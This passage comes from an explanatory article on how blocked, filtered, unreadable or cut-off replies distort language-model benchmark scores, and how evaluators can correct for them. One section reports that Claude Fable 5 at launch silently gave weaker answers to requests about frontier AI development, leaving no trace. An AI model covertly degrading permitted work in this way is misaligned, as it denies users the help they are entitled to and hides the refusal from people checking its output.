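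According to Digital Applied, Fable 5 trails Mythos 5 very slightly on almost all of the programming tests in the system card, and Anthropic attributes the gap to fallback rather than ability. A small gap is plausible even with fallback in a fifth of the Terminal-Bench trials, because Opus may have passed most of the trials it took over or handled only a few steps in them. Evaluators without access to Mythos 5 could not check this.

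### Safeguards that leave no trace

Every method so far relies on a record of which questions the filter affected, but at launch one of Fable 5's safeguards left no such record. When users asked for help developing frontier AI models, the model still replied, but less effectively. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

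A hidden safeguard is harder for an evaluator to deal with than a block. The weakened reply counts as an answered item, so the score is too low but nothing appears to be missing. Repeating the run or searching the logs does not help. The estimate of 0.03% gives little reassurance to someone who tests models on AI research tasks, because the safeguard was meant to catch those requests.

Anthropic reversed the decision soon after launch. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests do, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also rewrote the description in its system card. Evaluators can count these cases like any other block, as long as the classifier always flags them visibly.

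### A score for the model or for the service?

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable without help from Opus, from a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. The choice between them is partly about fairness, because the GPQA Diamond comparison put GPT-5.5's score against the combined score of two Claude models under one name. A reader who sees 93% beside "Claude Fable 5" will naturally assume it measures Fable's own knowledge.

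However, Opus only replaces answers that the filter removed, and gets no second try at questions that Fable answered wrongly. If Opus is no better than Fable on the blocked questions, the pair scores no higher than Fable would without the filter. The objection to blending is therefore stronger as a point about attribution than as a claim of unfair advantage.

Supporters of the practical approach argue that a benchmark should measure what people can actually use, and the public can't buy an unfiltered Fable. Davidovich and colleagues kept fallback on because organisations deploy Fable that way. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) also kept it on in *CLAWARENA-TEAM*, a test of how well one model manages others. Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 60.0, and they report in a note under the results table that they tested it as shipped, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

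This argument is complicated by the fact that Anthropic sells more than one service. Someone who asks GPQA questions in the Claude app gets something close to the 93% service. A company that sends them through the API without turning fallback on gets the 56% service, from the same model on the same day. An evaluator reporting what users receive therefore has to specify which users, and the result can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filter.

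This matters more the more often the second model is used. On the Vals Index, the two ways of counting Fable 5's fallbacks give scores 0.2 points apart, and either is fine for most purposes. On SRE Bench, fallback models took part in three quarters of Fable 5.1's tasks, including more than half of those that passed. The 22.9% score fairly describes that combined service, but using it to rank Fable 5.1 against another model would be a mistake.

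## What happens when an answer arrives but cannot be read?

A model can answer correctly and still get no credit if the scoring program can't find the answer in its reply. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply to a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Some scoring programs look only for a letter inside \boxed{}, the command that draws a box around a final answer in mathematical typesetting, so they mark this reply wrong.

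### Patterns and model readers

Most scoring programs extract answers by searching the reply for a fixed pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can miss an answer that is phrased slightly differently.

Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further on mathematics, which boxed its answers more often. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, a scoring program that read only boxed answers put the trained version 30.6 points ahead. Lyu's own program, which also accepts answers stated in a sentence, put it 9.8 points ahead. For the same replies, one other public program showed a gain of 1.0 point and another showed a loss of 1.8 points. Across four such pairs of small models, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the change in format. In one pair of larger models, the figure was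 about 2%.

A program can also try several patterns in turn. The one used in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) looks for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "The answer is", then for an answer in code blocks and formatted text, and finally applies rules specific to the task. The paper reports a success rate of 98.7%.

The alternative is to have a second model read the reply. Some evaluators do this only when patterns fail. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a small Qwen model for this, and *Promptception* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini and counts a reply as incorrect if that model can't find a valid letter either. Model readers handle unusual phrasing better than patterns do. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Lyu, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns often underestimate models'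 performance, but that model readers also make systematic mistakes.

The reader may work out an answer that the tested model never gave, so Berriche and colleagues told theirs, GPT-5.4, to copy the stated answer without correcting or inferring anything. Human checkers agreed with it on all 80 decisions in a random sample, and it was right on 113 of 120 replies chosen because they were hard to read. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade most of the replies. The two readers agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored its own replies only 0.2 points higher than Sonnet did.

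### Four causes of an unreadable reply

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format: the answer is there, but not in the expected form | Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, often gave the right letter and then kept writing. It scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning did | Score the stored replies again |
| Cut-off reply: the model reaches the token cap before it answers | Qwen models on 49 of 450 mathematics questions | Run again with a higher cap |
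| Empty reply: no text at all | Foundation-Sec, another cybersecurity model, on 490 of 500 questions in the CyberMetric test | Find the cause and run again |
| Faulty extractor: the program looks in the wrong place | A program took the first letter in the reply, which came from the model's repetition of the options | Correct the program and score again |

The evaluator may be able to recover an answer from the stored text in the first and last cases, but not in the other two. For example, CyberMetric's prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Foundation-Sec mostly returned nothing, and the open-weight model Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404 questions. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and asked again, Gemma-4's score rose from 4.0% to 95.2%.

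A faulty extractor can also return a wrong letter, which is harder to notice because the answer rate stays high. On one task in the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the options in 950 of 1,072 replies. Many of the extracted letters were unrelated to the model's choice. The model scored 11.4% before repairs and 78.5% after them.

On mathematics problems, missing answers seem more common than faulty programs. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) traced most extraction failures on the MATH benchmark to replies that lacked the requested boxed answer.

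### The audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues' audit, which also found the error messages scored as answers in SecEval, measured how much unreadable answers matter. It covered eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Two of the ten models were closed (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and eight were open-weight, four of them specialised in cybersecurity. The researchers turned off the providers' content filters, so blocks did not affect the results.

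They first ran each benchmark as published, filling in settings its makers had left out. They then ran a repaired version with the same questions and answer key but clearer prompts, enough tokens, and GPT-5.4 to read the answers.

In CTI-Bench's root-cause mapping task, a model reads a description of a security flaw and gives the catalogue number of the underlying weakness. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to two of 1,000 questions, and both were right. Another 945 replies contained text (for example, the same six-digit number repeated) but no catalogue number, and 53 were empty.

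| How the score is computed | Gemma-4's accuracy | Rank among the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Over answered items, as in the published program | 100.0% | 1st |
| Over attempted items | 0.2% | 10th |
| Repaired pipeline, over attempted items | 70.9% | 5th |

Neither denominator gives an accurate estimate of the model's ability. The first figure is 29 points above the repaired score of 70.9%, and the second is 71 points below it. The worst-case bounds, 0.2% and 100%, rule out almost nothing. Learning more required asking the questions again. The repaired score comes from new replies to a different prompt, so it measures Gemma-4's ability when the test works, not how the 998 unreadable replies would have scored.

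The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task for which the two denominators give accuracies more than five points apart. In all 19, accuracy over answered items is closer to the repaired score. It is within seven points of that score in 12 of them, but off by more than 20 in the other seven. In six of those seven it is too low, so dropping unreadable replies can understate a model's accuracy. On one SECURE task, Gemma-4 scored 58.3% on the few replies the program could read and 92.3% after repairs. The program may also have misread some of the replies in that first group.

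In one AthenaBench task, models rate the severity of a flaw. The benchmark's published program also drops ratings it can't read, which affected nine of the ten models. Counting those ratings as having the largest possible error lowered scores by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma-4 fell furthest, from 85.4% to zero, although it scored 87.8% after repairs.

The penalty explains part of that drop. An unreadable rating counts as an error of 10 on the severity scale, but the score reaches zero at an average error of 7.7. So Gemma-4 could have rated a quarter of the questions well and still scored zero.

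RedSage-Bench lost answers because its software used a line break as a stop sequence, which means it ended a reply at the first line break. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut off every reply before the answer. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on 30,000 questions, and its accuracy over answered items would have been undefined because there were none. It scored 85.9% once the researchers removed the stop sequence and gave it enough tokens to finish reasoning.

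The repairs moved every model except GPT-5.4 by at least three places on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On a 100-question computer security test, all four specialised models fell by three to seven places, so a company choosing a security model from the original ranking could have been misled. Unreadable replies caused only some of these moves, because the repairs also changed prompts and scoring rules.

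### Cut-off replies under equal token caps

When every model has the same token cap, wordy models lose more answers. In Yang and Hou's test on MATH questions, a 2,048-token cap cut off 49 of 450 Qwen replies (10.9%) before the final answer, but only 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies (1.7%). Another three Qwen and two DeepSeek replies ended normally without a readable answer.

When the researchers raised DeepSeek's cap to 8,192 tokens, the cap no longer cut off any replies before the answer. The automatic scorer marked three of the five recovered answers right. The researchers didn't run Qwen on MATH with the higher cap, so it is unknown how many of its 49 lost answers would have been right.

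The automatic scorer marked 373 of Qwen's 450 replies correct (82.9%) and 225 of DeepSeek's 300 (75.0%), but it missed many correct answers. Three model judges rechecked 24 Qwen and 70 DeepSeek replies that it had not marked correct, and their verdicts put DeepSeek ahead. The published counts also show how dropping the replies without a readable answer affects each comparison.

| Scoring | Unreadable replies count as wrong | Unreadable replies dropped |
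|---|---|---|
| Automatic scorer | Qwen ahead by 8 points | Qwen ahead by 17 |
| After the judges' recheck (unanimous verdicts) | DeepSeek ahead by 7 | Qwen ahead by about 2 |

After the recheck, DeepSeek's lead therefore comes entirely from Qwen's lost answers, nearly all of which were lost to the cap. Yang and Hou warn that the recheck covered a smaller share of Qwen's failures, but 49 of the 53 Qwen replies left out were the cut-off ones, which contained no answer to check.

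A low cap affects reasoning models most because they write longer replies. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests of basic arithmetic, Phi-4 wrote 379 tokens on average and Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 6,781. A cap of 1,024 tokens would rarely affect Phi-4 but would cut off most of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's replies. The researchers report that reasoning models' accuracy fell from 72% to 44% under that cap.

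A change in the prompt can produce the same effect. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) asked models either to reason in full sentences or to write in telegram style, with caps of 400 and 300 tokens. On science and mathematics questions, telegram style appeared to improve the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, by 35.3 points. But the share of readable answers also rose, from 49% to 88%. If the model was right on 90% of its readable replies in both styles, that rise alone would add 35 points. Adeyemi and colleagues credit a gain to the model only if at least 95% of its full-sentence replies were readable. Several closed models also failed this check.

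### Which models lose answers this way?

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. Larger models usually followed the instruction more reliably. When models had to answer from a given passage, for example, unreadable replies lowered the smallest Llama-3 model's score by 18.1 points and the largest's by 0.1. Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models of every size followed the format almost perfectly on those tasks.

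The largest Llama-3 model, with 70 billion parameters, did far worse on mathematics, where the program failed to read more than 60% of its replies. The figure for the largest Qwen-3 model was about 20%. The unreadable replies lowered the Llama model's score by 29 points. By the earlier formula, that loss equals the share of unreadable replies times the model's accuracy on them, so a little under half of them must have been correct.

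A scoring program can extract an answer and still fail to match it to the answer key. On multiple-choice tests, the largest Qwen-3 model lost 23.8 points and dropped about 18 places out of 36. Unreadable replies caused only half a point of the loss. The rest came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match, so excluding unreadable replies would have left nearly all of the error in place.

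Closed models tend to lose fewer answers to formatting than open-weight models do. In the cybersecurity audit, all eight open-weight models appear in the list of 19 large differences, and neither closed model does. Evaluators may contribute to this gap. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) took the low failure rates of closed models as a sign that its prompts and extraction worked, and did not try further to reduce the higher rates of some open models.

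Dropping unreadable replies can therefore favour small open-weight models. When only readable answers were counted, Primus-Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter cybersecurity model, scored 100% on a SECURE task about software weaknesses, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 94.6% and GPT-5.4 at 94.3%. It had given readable answers to only 9.4% of the questions. After repairs, it scored 94.1%, just behind the two closed models, which both scored 95.0%.

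Provider blocks, by contrast, remove answers mainly from some closed models. Suppose a closed model loses 20 of 200 answers to a filter, a small open model loses 20 to bad formatting, and each gets 144 of the other 180 right. If the evaluator drops only the blocked answers and counts the unreadable ones as wrong, the closed model leads 80% to 72%. Dropping only the unreadable answers and counting the blocked ones as wrong reverses the scores.

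### Should unreadable replies count as wrong?

Evaluators who exclude unreadable replies argue that a test of knowledge shouldn't also be a test of formatting. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks is meant to measure whether a model follows a format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regard formatting as a useful skill that evaluators should measure separately. Some answers are also lost because of the evaluator's mistakes, as with Qwen3.6's empty replies on RedSage-Bench. Counting those replies as failures doesn't measure the model's knowledge of security.

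But a program that can skip replies may skip the hard ones. Lyu's program counts a reply without a stated answer as wrong, because it could otherwise raise its own accuracy by abstaining. Token caps, like timeouts, also tend to remove hard questions. Some replies contain no answer that anyone could find, and a person marking an exam would give them no credit. In one root-cause mapping reply, the open-weight model Llama-3.3 named the correct weakness, then contradicted itself, listed several others and never settled on one.

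How an evaluator should treat an unreadable reply depends on why it is unreadable. If the reply states an answer, the evaluator should improve the extractor and grade the answer. If a stop sequence, a confusing prompt or a low output limit prevented the answer, the evaluator should fix the problem and ask again. The remaining cases are mostly the model's own failures to answer, and it is reasonable to count them as wrong.

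After such repairs, the choice of denominator matters much less. In the audit's repaired runs, GPT-5.4 found no answer in 1,733 of 486,620 replies, or 0.4%. On tasks without answer options, the rate was about 2%, which could still change the order of closely ranked models.

### Random guesses in place of missing answers

Some scoring rules replace an unreadable answer with a random guess. In *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a test of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, the scoring program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and picks an option at random if it finds neither.

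With k options per question, the expected score is r·a + (1 − r)/k. For the closed model in the earlier 200-question example, random guesses among ten options would raise the score over attempted items from 68% to 70%, and guesses among four would raise it to 73%. The rule assumes that the model knows nothing about the questions with unreadable replies, which is clearly untrue of a reply like "B) 5 m/s". It also hides the unreadable replies, because every question now has an answer. A request that failed on the provider's server could also be given a random guess if the harness stored it as an empty reply.

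The released code may not follow the paper exactly. According to *ABCD* (2026), which adapted MMLU-Pro's patterns, the evaluation code takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply when two patterns fail to match. *ABCD* calls this a random choice, but the result depends on the reply's text. Because "I" and "A" are also English words, this rule would record the refusal "I can't help with that" as answer I.

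The public instructions for the code in TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro* (2024) list several extraction methods and describe the choice among them as having a minor effect on results. They do not mention picking a random option when the program finds no answer. To find out whether a particular MMLU-Pro score includes these random guesses, an evaluator has to check the version of the scoring script that produced it.

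One sample command in the instructions also retries wrong answers up to twice. If the script keeps a correct retry, a model that guesses among ten options will score 27% instead of 10%.

Such details matter most when scores are close. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.38% and Claude Opus 5 second with 91.59%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off. If the program could not read 1% of a model's replies and guessed those answers instead, a model scoring this high would lose about 0.8 points, roughly the gap between first and second place.

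## How can two models be compared when they answered different questions?

If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second student may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to explain why evaluators should compare models on the same questions. Missing answers cause the same problem within a single benchmark. If a filter blocks 40 questions for one model and a token cap cuts off the other model's answers to 40 different questions, the two scores cover different sets of questions.

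An evaluator can compare the models only on questions that both answered, reweight the subjects, estimate how hard each question is, or calculate the smallest and largest possible gap between their scores.

### Using only the shared questions

If the evaluator drops every question that either model failed to answer, both models are scored on the same questions. The evaluator can then compare them question by question, which measures the gap between them more precisely.

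Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. Let dᵢ be model A's score on question i minus model B's. With right-or-wrong scoring, dᵢ is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. For n shared questions with an average difference of d̄, the paired standard error is

SE(A − B) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Pairing makes it smaller because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little.

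In the earlier example with 200 questions, the closed model answered 160 and got 136 right. Suppose the open model got 124 of the same 160 right, so the gap is 7.5 points. Both models were right on 116 questions, only the closed model on 20, only the open model on 8, and neither on 16. The unpaired standard error is 4.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gap is −1 to +16 points, which includes zero. The paired standard error is 3.3 points, so the interval is about +1 to +14 points.

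The gain is similar on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Wang estimates that when two models score around 50%, the gap between them must be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing and about 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

The more models are compared, the more likely it is that some gap will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. It also compared six open models on 1,497 shared MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards. Even complete results often leave no clear winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more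 than one model in the leading tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks.

### What the shared questions leave out

The number of shared questions shrinks quickly as models are added. If ten models each lose a different random 5% of a benchmark, all ten will have answered about 60% of the questions (0.95¹⁰). With twenty models, the share falls to about 36%. An evaluator could instead compare each pair of models on the questions both answered, which would keep about 90% of the benchmark. But the results may then be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, because each pair is compared on a different set of questions.

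Comparing models only on the tasks they all answered can exclude most of a benchmark if one model is heavily filtered. Filtering removed 1,309 of GlobeBench's 1,632 tasks for Claude Fable 5, so a table limited to shared tasks would keep at most 323. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems, instead ranks only models that completed every task. This keeps all the tasks but gives readers no results for the models left out.

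Some researchers check whether missing results follow a pattern before they drop models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) removed 181 of 4,576 models with incomplete results after finding no relationship between missing results and model size, publication date or overall performance. Such a check can miss a relationship with something the researchers did not measure. *BayesAME* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating models, removed records with values missing because of timeouts, formatting discrepancies or incomplete entries. Timeouts mostly remove long replies, so the records lost to them are unlikely to be a random sample.

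Scoring only the shared questions also changes what the benchmark tests if the missing answers are concentrated in one subject. In the earlier example, the filter blocked half of the 80 biology questions for the closed model. The table adds possible results for the open model.

| | Biology | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, shared questions | 28 of 40 (70%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
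| Open model, shared questions | 36 of 40 (90%) | 88 of 120 (73%) | 124 of 160 (77.5%) |
| Open model, all questions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 88 of 120 (73%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Biology makes up 40% of the full benchmark but only 25% of the shared questions. The closed model is weaker at biology, so its lead of 7.5 points comes partly from comparing the models only on shared questions. The paired standard error does not include this bias, because it measures only how much the gap might vary with a different sample of questions.

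### Giving each subject its original share

Reweighting, used earlier for a single score, can also correct the gap between two models. The evaluator calculates the gap separately for each subject and then averages the gaps, using each subject's share of the full benchmark. The closed model trails by 20 points in biology and leads by 16.7 in the other subjects, so its overall lead is

0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 16.7 = +2 points

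This assumes that, within each subject, the gap between the models is the same on the missing questions as on the shared ones. The open model's answers provide a partial check. It got 36 of the 40 blocked biology questions right and 36 of the 40 unblocked ones, so the blocked questions were no harder for it, though they could still be harder for the closed model. If the open model had scored much lower on the blocked half, the evaluator would need smaller groups, such as genetics and physiology, or a different method.

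Reweighting fails when a whole subject is missing. If the filter blocked all 80 biology questions, the closed model would lead by 16.7 points on the remaining questions, but there would be no biology result to reweight. The closed model's accuracy on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The evaluator can still publish the comparison if the title makes clear that it excludes biology.

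Reweighting is also unreliable when a subset has only a few answers. In the second RareBench run by Okonkwo and colleagues, RAMEDIS made up 56% of the cases but only two of the answers, so reweighting would make each of those two answers worth 28% of the score.

### Estimating how hard each question is

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

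P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Missing answers drop out of the calculation, but a model gets more credit for success on hard questions than on easy ones.

Suppose model A gets 70% of a hard set right (b = 1) and model B gets 90% of an easy set right (b = −1), with a = 1 for every question. Solving for θ gives 1.85 for A and 1.20 for B. On questions of medium difficulty (b = 0), the formula predicts that A would score 86% and B 77%, so A ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

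Estimates of question difficulty have to come from models that answered questions in both sets. Otherwise nobody can tell whether one set was harder or the models that took it were weaker. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separate question sets this way, by aligning the results of models that answered several sets.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested the method on simulated data. One simulation included results for 67% of the possible pairings of eight security products with attack types. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and one strong product faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while the item response model recovered the order exactly. However, Kang generated the results with the same formula he then fitted to them. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when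 its assumptions hold, but it is less certain that they hold for real models.

One assumption is that a single ability, θ, explains all of a model's results, so a model with a higher θ must have a higher chance of success on every question. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug on a logical deduction task.

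A new version of a model can do better on some questions and worse on others. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on olympiad mathematics, the newer model was reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score can't represent changes in both directions.

This matters most when a filter removes a whole subject, such as biology. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score would then estimate its biology performance from its answers in mathematics and physics. Luo and colleagues use an extended version that also places AI models and questions on a map, where a shorter distance means a better chance of a correct answer. This version can represent strengths in particular areas, but an AI model's position still depends on which questions it answered.

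The standard method also assumes that answers are missing at random. Researchers have argued for years about this assumption in PISA, an international test of school students, because students may skip questions they can't answer. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) tested both sides' methods in a simulation. Scoring skipped questions as wrong gave biased results when skipping depended only on a student's general tendency to respond. Models based on that assumption about skipping gave biased results when students skipped only questions they would have got wrong.

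In the PISA 2018 mathematics test, scoring missing answers as wrong fitted most countries' data better than modelling students' tendency to respond separately. The choice between these methods substantially changed some countries' average scores. Whether an answer was missing depended much more on whether it would have been correct for open-ended questions than for multiple-choice ones.

For AI benchmarks, the PISA result probably applies better to timeouts and unreadable replies than to blocked questions. A student who skips a question often knows that they can't solve it, and a model may reason until the time limit because it is stuck. But a filter that reads only the question blocks it whether or not the model could solve it. PISA itself still scores skipped questions as wrong, but since 2015 it has treated questions at the end that a student did not reach as never asked, according to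 *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*.

### Rankings from incomplete score tables

Sometimes a model's results are missing for whole benchmarks, not just individual questions. Every Eval Ever, a public collection of question-level results, covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection had results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations, and that 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common, and therefore no shared questions to compare them on.

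*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) combines rankings instead of scores. Suppose a benchmark ranks A above B and has no result for C. C could come first, second or third, and the method gives these three orders equal weight. C beats A in one of them and B in two. The method then adds up these shares across benchmarks to get an overall ranking. When the researchers deleted scores at random, this ranking changed less than one based on average scores. But if C has no result because a filter blocked the whole benchmark, there is no reason to treat the three orders as equally likely.

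Other methods predict the missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The paper found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in scores, and used them to predict the rest. When known scores were hidden, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. With a five-point margin on the true scores, the predictions preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings. The predictions are useful for deciding which benchmarks to run, but too imprecise to rank two leading models that are a point apart.

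Helm and colleagues compare models through their answers to similar questions, using the text of the replies as well as the scores. They tested the method on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever by removing results from a complete table and predicting the missing scores. Its average error was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for a method that used only the scores.

These tests measure how well the methods recover scores that someone had already obtained. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented in their table, so its gaps are not random. A prediction for a blocked benchmark could also be far off if the model is unusually good or bad at that subject.

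Statistical adjustment may change the ranking very little. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) re-ranked agents that had not all attempted the same tasks, using mixed models, which estimate the effects of the AI model, the task and the surrounding software separately. On six benchmarks, the new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original leaderboards. The study treats this agreement as a measure of how sensitive the rankings are to the adjustment, not how accurate they are, since either ranking could be wrong.

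### Bounds on the gap

Worst-case bounds also work for the difference between two models' scores. To find the smallest possible lead of model A over model B, the evaluator counts all of A's missing answers as wrong and all of B's as right. Reversing these assumptions gives the largest possible lead. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) uses the same approach for survey respondents who rank only some of the options.

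The width of the range of possible score differences is the sum of the two models' missing shares. If each model loses 20 of 200 questions, or 10%, the range is 20 points wide. This is true even if they lose the same 20, because either model might have answered all of them correctly while the other answered none correctly.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that such bounds often include zero, so they don't show which side is ahead. They can still show which model is ahead when the lead is large enough. On the text part of MedXpertQA, Fable scored 57.7% even with its blocked questions counted as wrong, and its best rival, GPT-5, scored 54.6%. Fable's lead is therefore between 3.1 and 15.6 points, however it would have answered the blocked questions.

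On MedQA, the bounds are too wide to show which model would score higher. Fable answered 1,015 of the 1,273 questions correctly and 36 incorrectly, and the filter blocked the other 222. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 1,209 correctly. Across the whole benchmark, Fable could be anywhere from 15.2 points behind Opus 4.8, if all the blocked questions are counted as wrong, to 2.2 points ahead, if they are all counted as right.

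### Reworking the MedQA totals

Okonkwo and colleagues compare Fable's 96.6% on the 1,051 questions it answered with its rivals' scores on all 1,273. A fair comparison would use the rivals' scores on the same 1,051 questions, which the study does not report. Readers can calculate limits on those scores from the study's published totals, although the study does not do so.

As calculated earlier, each rival got at least 179 of the 222 blocked questions right, so Opus 4.8 got between 179 and 222 of them right. Subtracting these numbers from its total of 1,209 correct answers leaves between 987 and 1,030 on the questions Fable answered, an accuracy of 93.9% to 98.0%.

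The same steps give ranges for the other two rivals:

| Model | Right out of 1,273 | Right out of the 1,051 Fable answered | Accuracy on those 1,051 | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 1,222 | 1,000 to 1,043 | 95.1% to 99.2% | −2.7 to +1.4 points |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1,209 | 987 to 1,030 | 93.9% to 98.0% | −1.4 to +2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 1,200 | 978 to 1,021 | 93.1% to 97.1% | −0.6 to +3.5 |

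The published totals therefore do not show whether Fable leads any of the three on the questions it answered. On those questions, Fable is ahead of Opus 4.8 if Opus got more than 194 (87%) of the 222 blocked questions right. That seems likely, since Opus scored 95.0% overall, unless the blocked questions were unusually hard. For GPT-5, the threshold is 207 (93%), which is closer to its overall score of 96.0%.

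Reweighting narrows the range further, but it requires another assumption, that the blocked questions in each part of the exam were as easy for Fable as the ones it answered. The published percentages imply that Step 1, the basic-science part, accounts for about 474 of the answered questions and 205 of the blocked ones. The study does not report how many of Fable's 36 wrong answers were in Step 1. Its reweighted score would be 95.9% if all of them were and 97.1% if none were. Either way, Fable would beat Opus 4.8's 95.0%, but it could score above or below GPT-5.

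*What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare two ranking systems from published totals. It starts with worst-case bounds for each user, then rules out combinations that contradict the published count for each item. For MedQA, a file showing which questions each model got right would replace the ranges in the table with exact scores, without new requests to any provider.

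## How do missing answers distort tests of safety, bias and dangerous capability?

In an ability test, a missing answer that stays in the denominator lowers the score and makes the model look worse. A missing answer counted the same way in a test of harmful requests makes the model look safer, because it lowers the measured rate of harmful answers.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to two models that behave identically. Each gives a harmful answer 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. Model A replies to all 200, and 60 replies are harmful (30%). Rate limits stop 80 random requests to model B, and 36 of its 120 replies are harmful. If the evaluator divides by 200, B's rate is 18%, and B looks much safer than A. If both models also have an accuracy of 80% on an ability test, the same failures have the opposite effect there:

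| Test | Model A | Model B, failed requests in the denominator | How B looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: share of answers that are right | 160 of 200 (80%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | Less able |
| Harmful requests: share answered harmfully | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | Safer |

B's harmful-answer rate could be anywhere from 18%, if all its missing answers would have been safe, to 58%, if all would have been harmful. Counting them as safe is therefore the least cautious choice, unlike counting missing answers as wrong in an ability test, which is cautious because it gives the lowest possible score.

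Dropping the failed requests gives the right rate here (36 of 120, or 30%) because the rate limits blocked requests at random. It would not correct for timeouts, which are more likely to remove harmful answers, since a refusal is often a sentence or two and a detailed harmful answer takes much longer to write. If a time limit removed 30 of A's 60 harmful answers and none of its refusals, A's measured rate would fall from 30% to 15% if the missing answers were counted as safe, and to 17.6% if they were dropped.

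### What counts as a safe answer?

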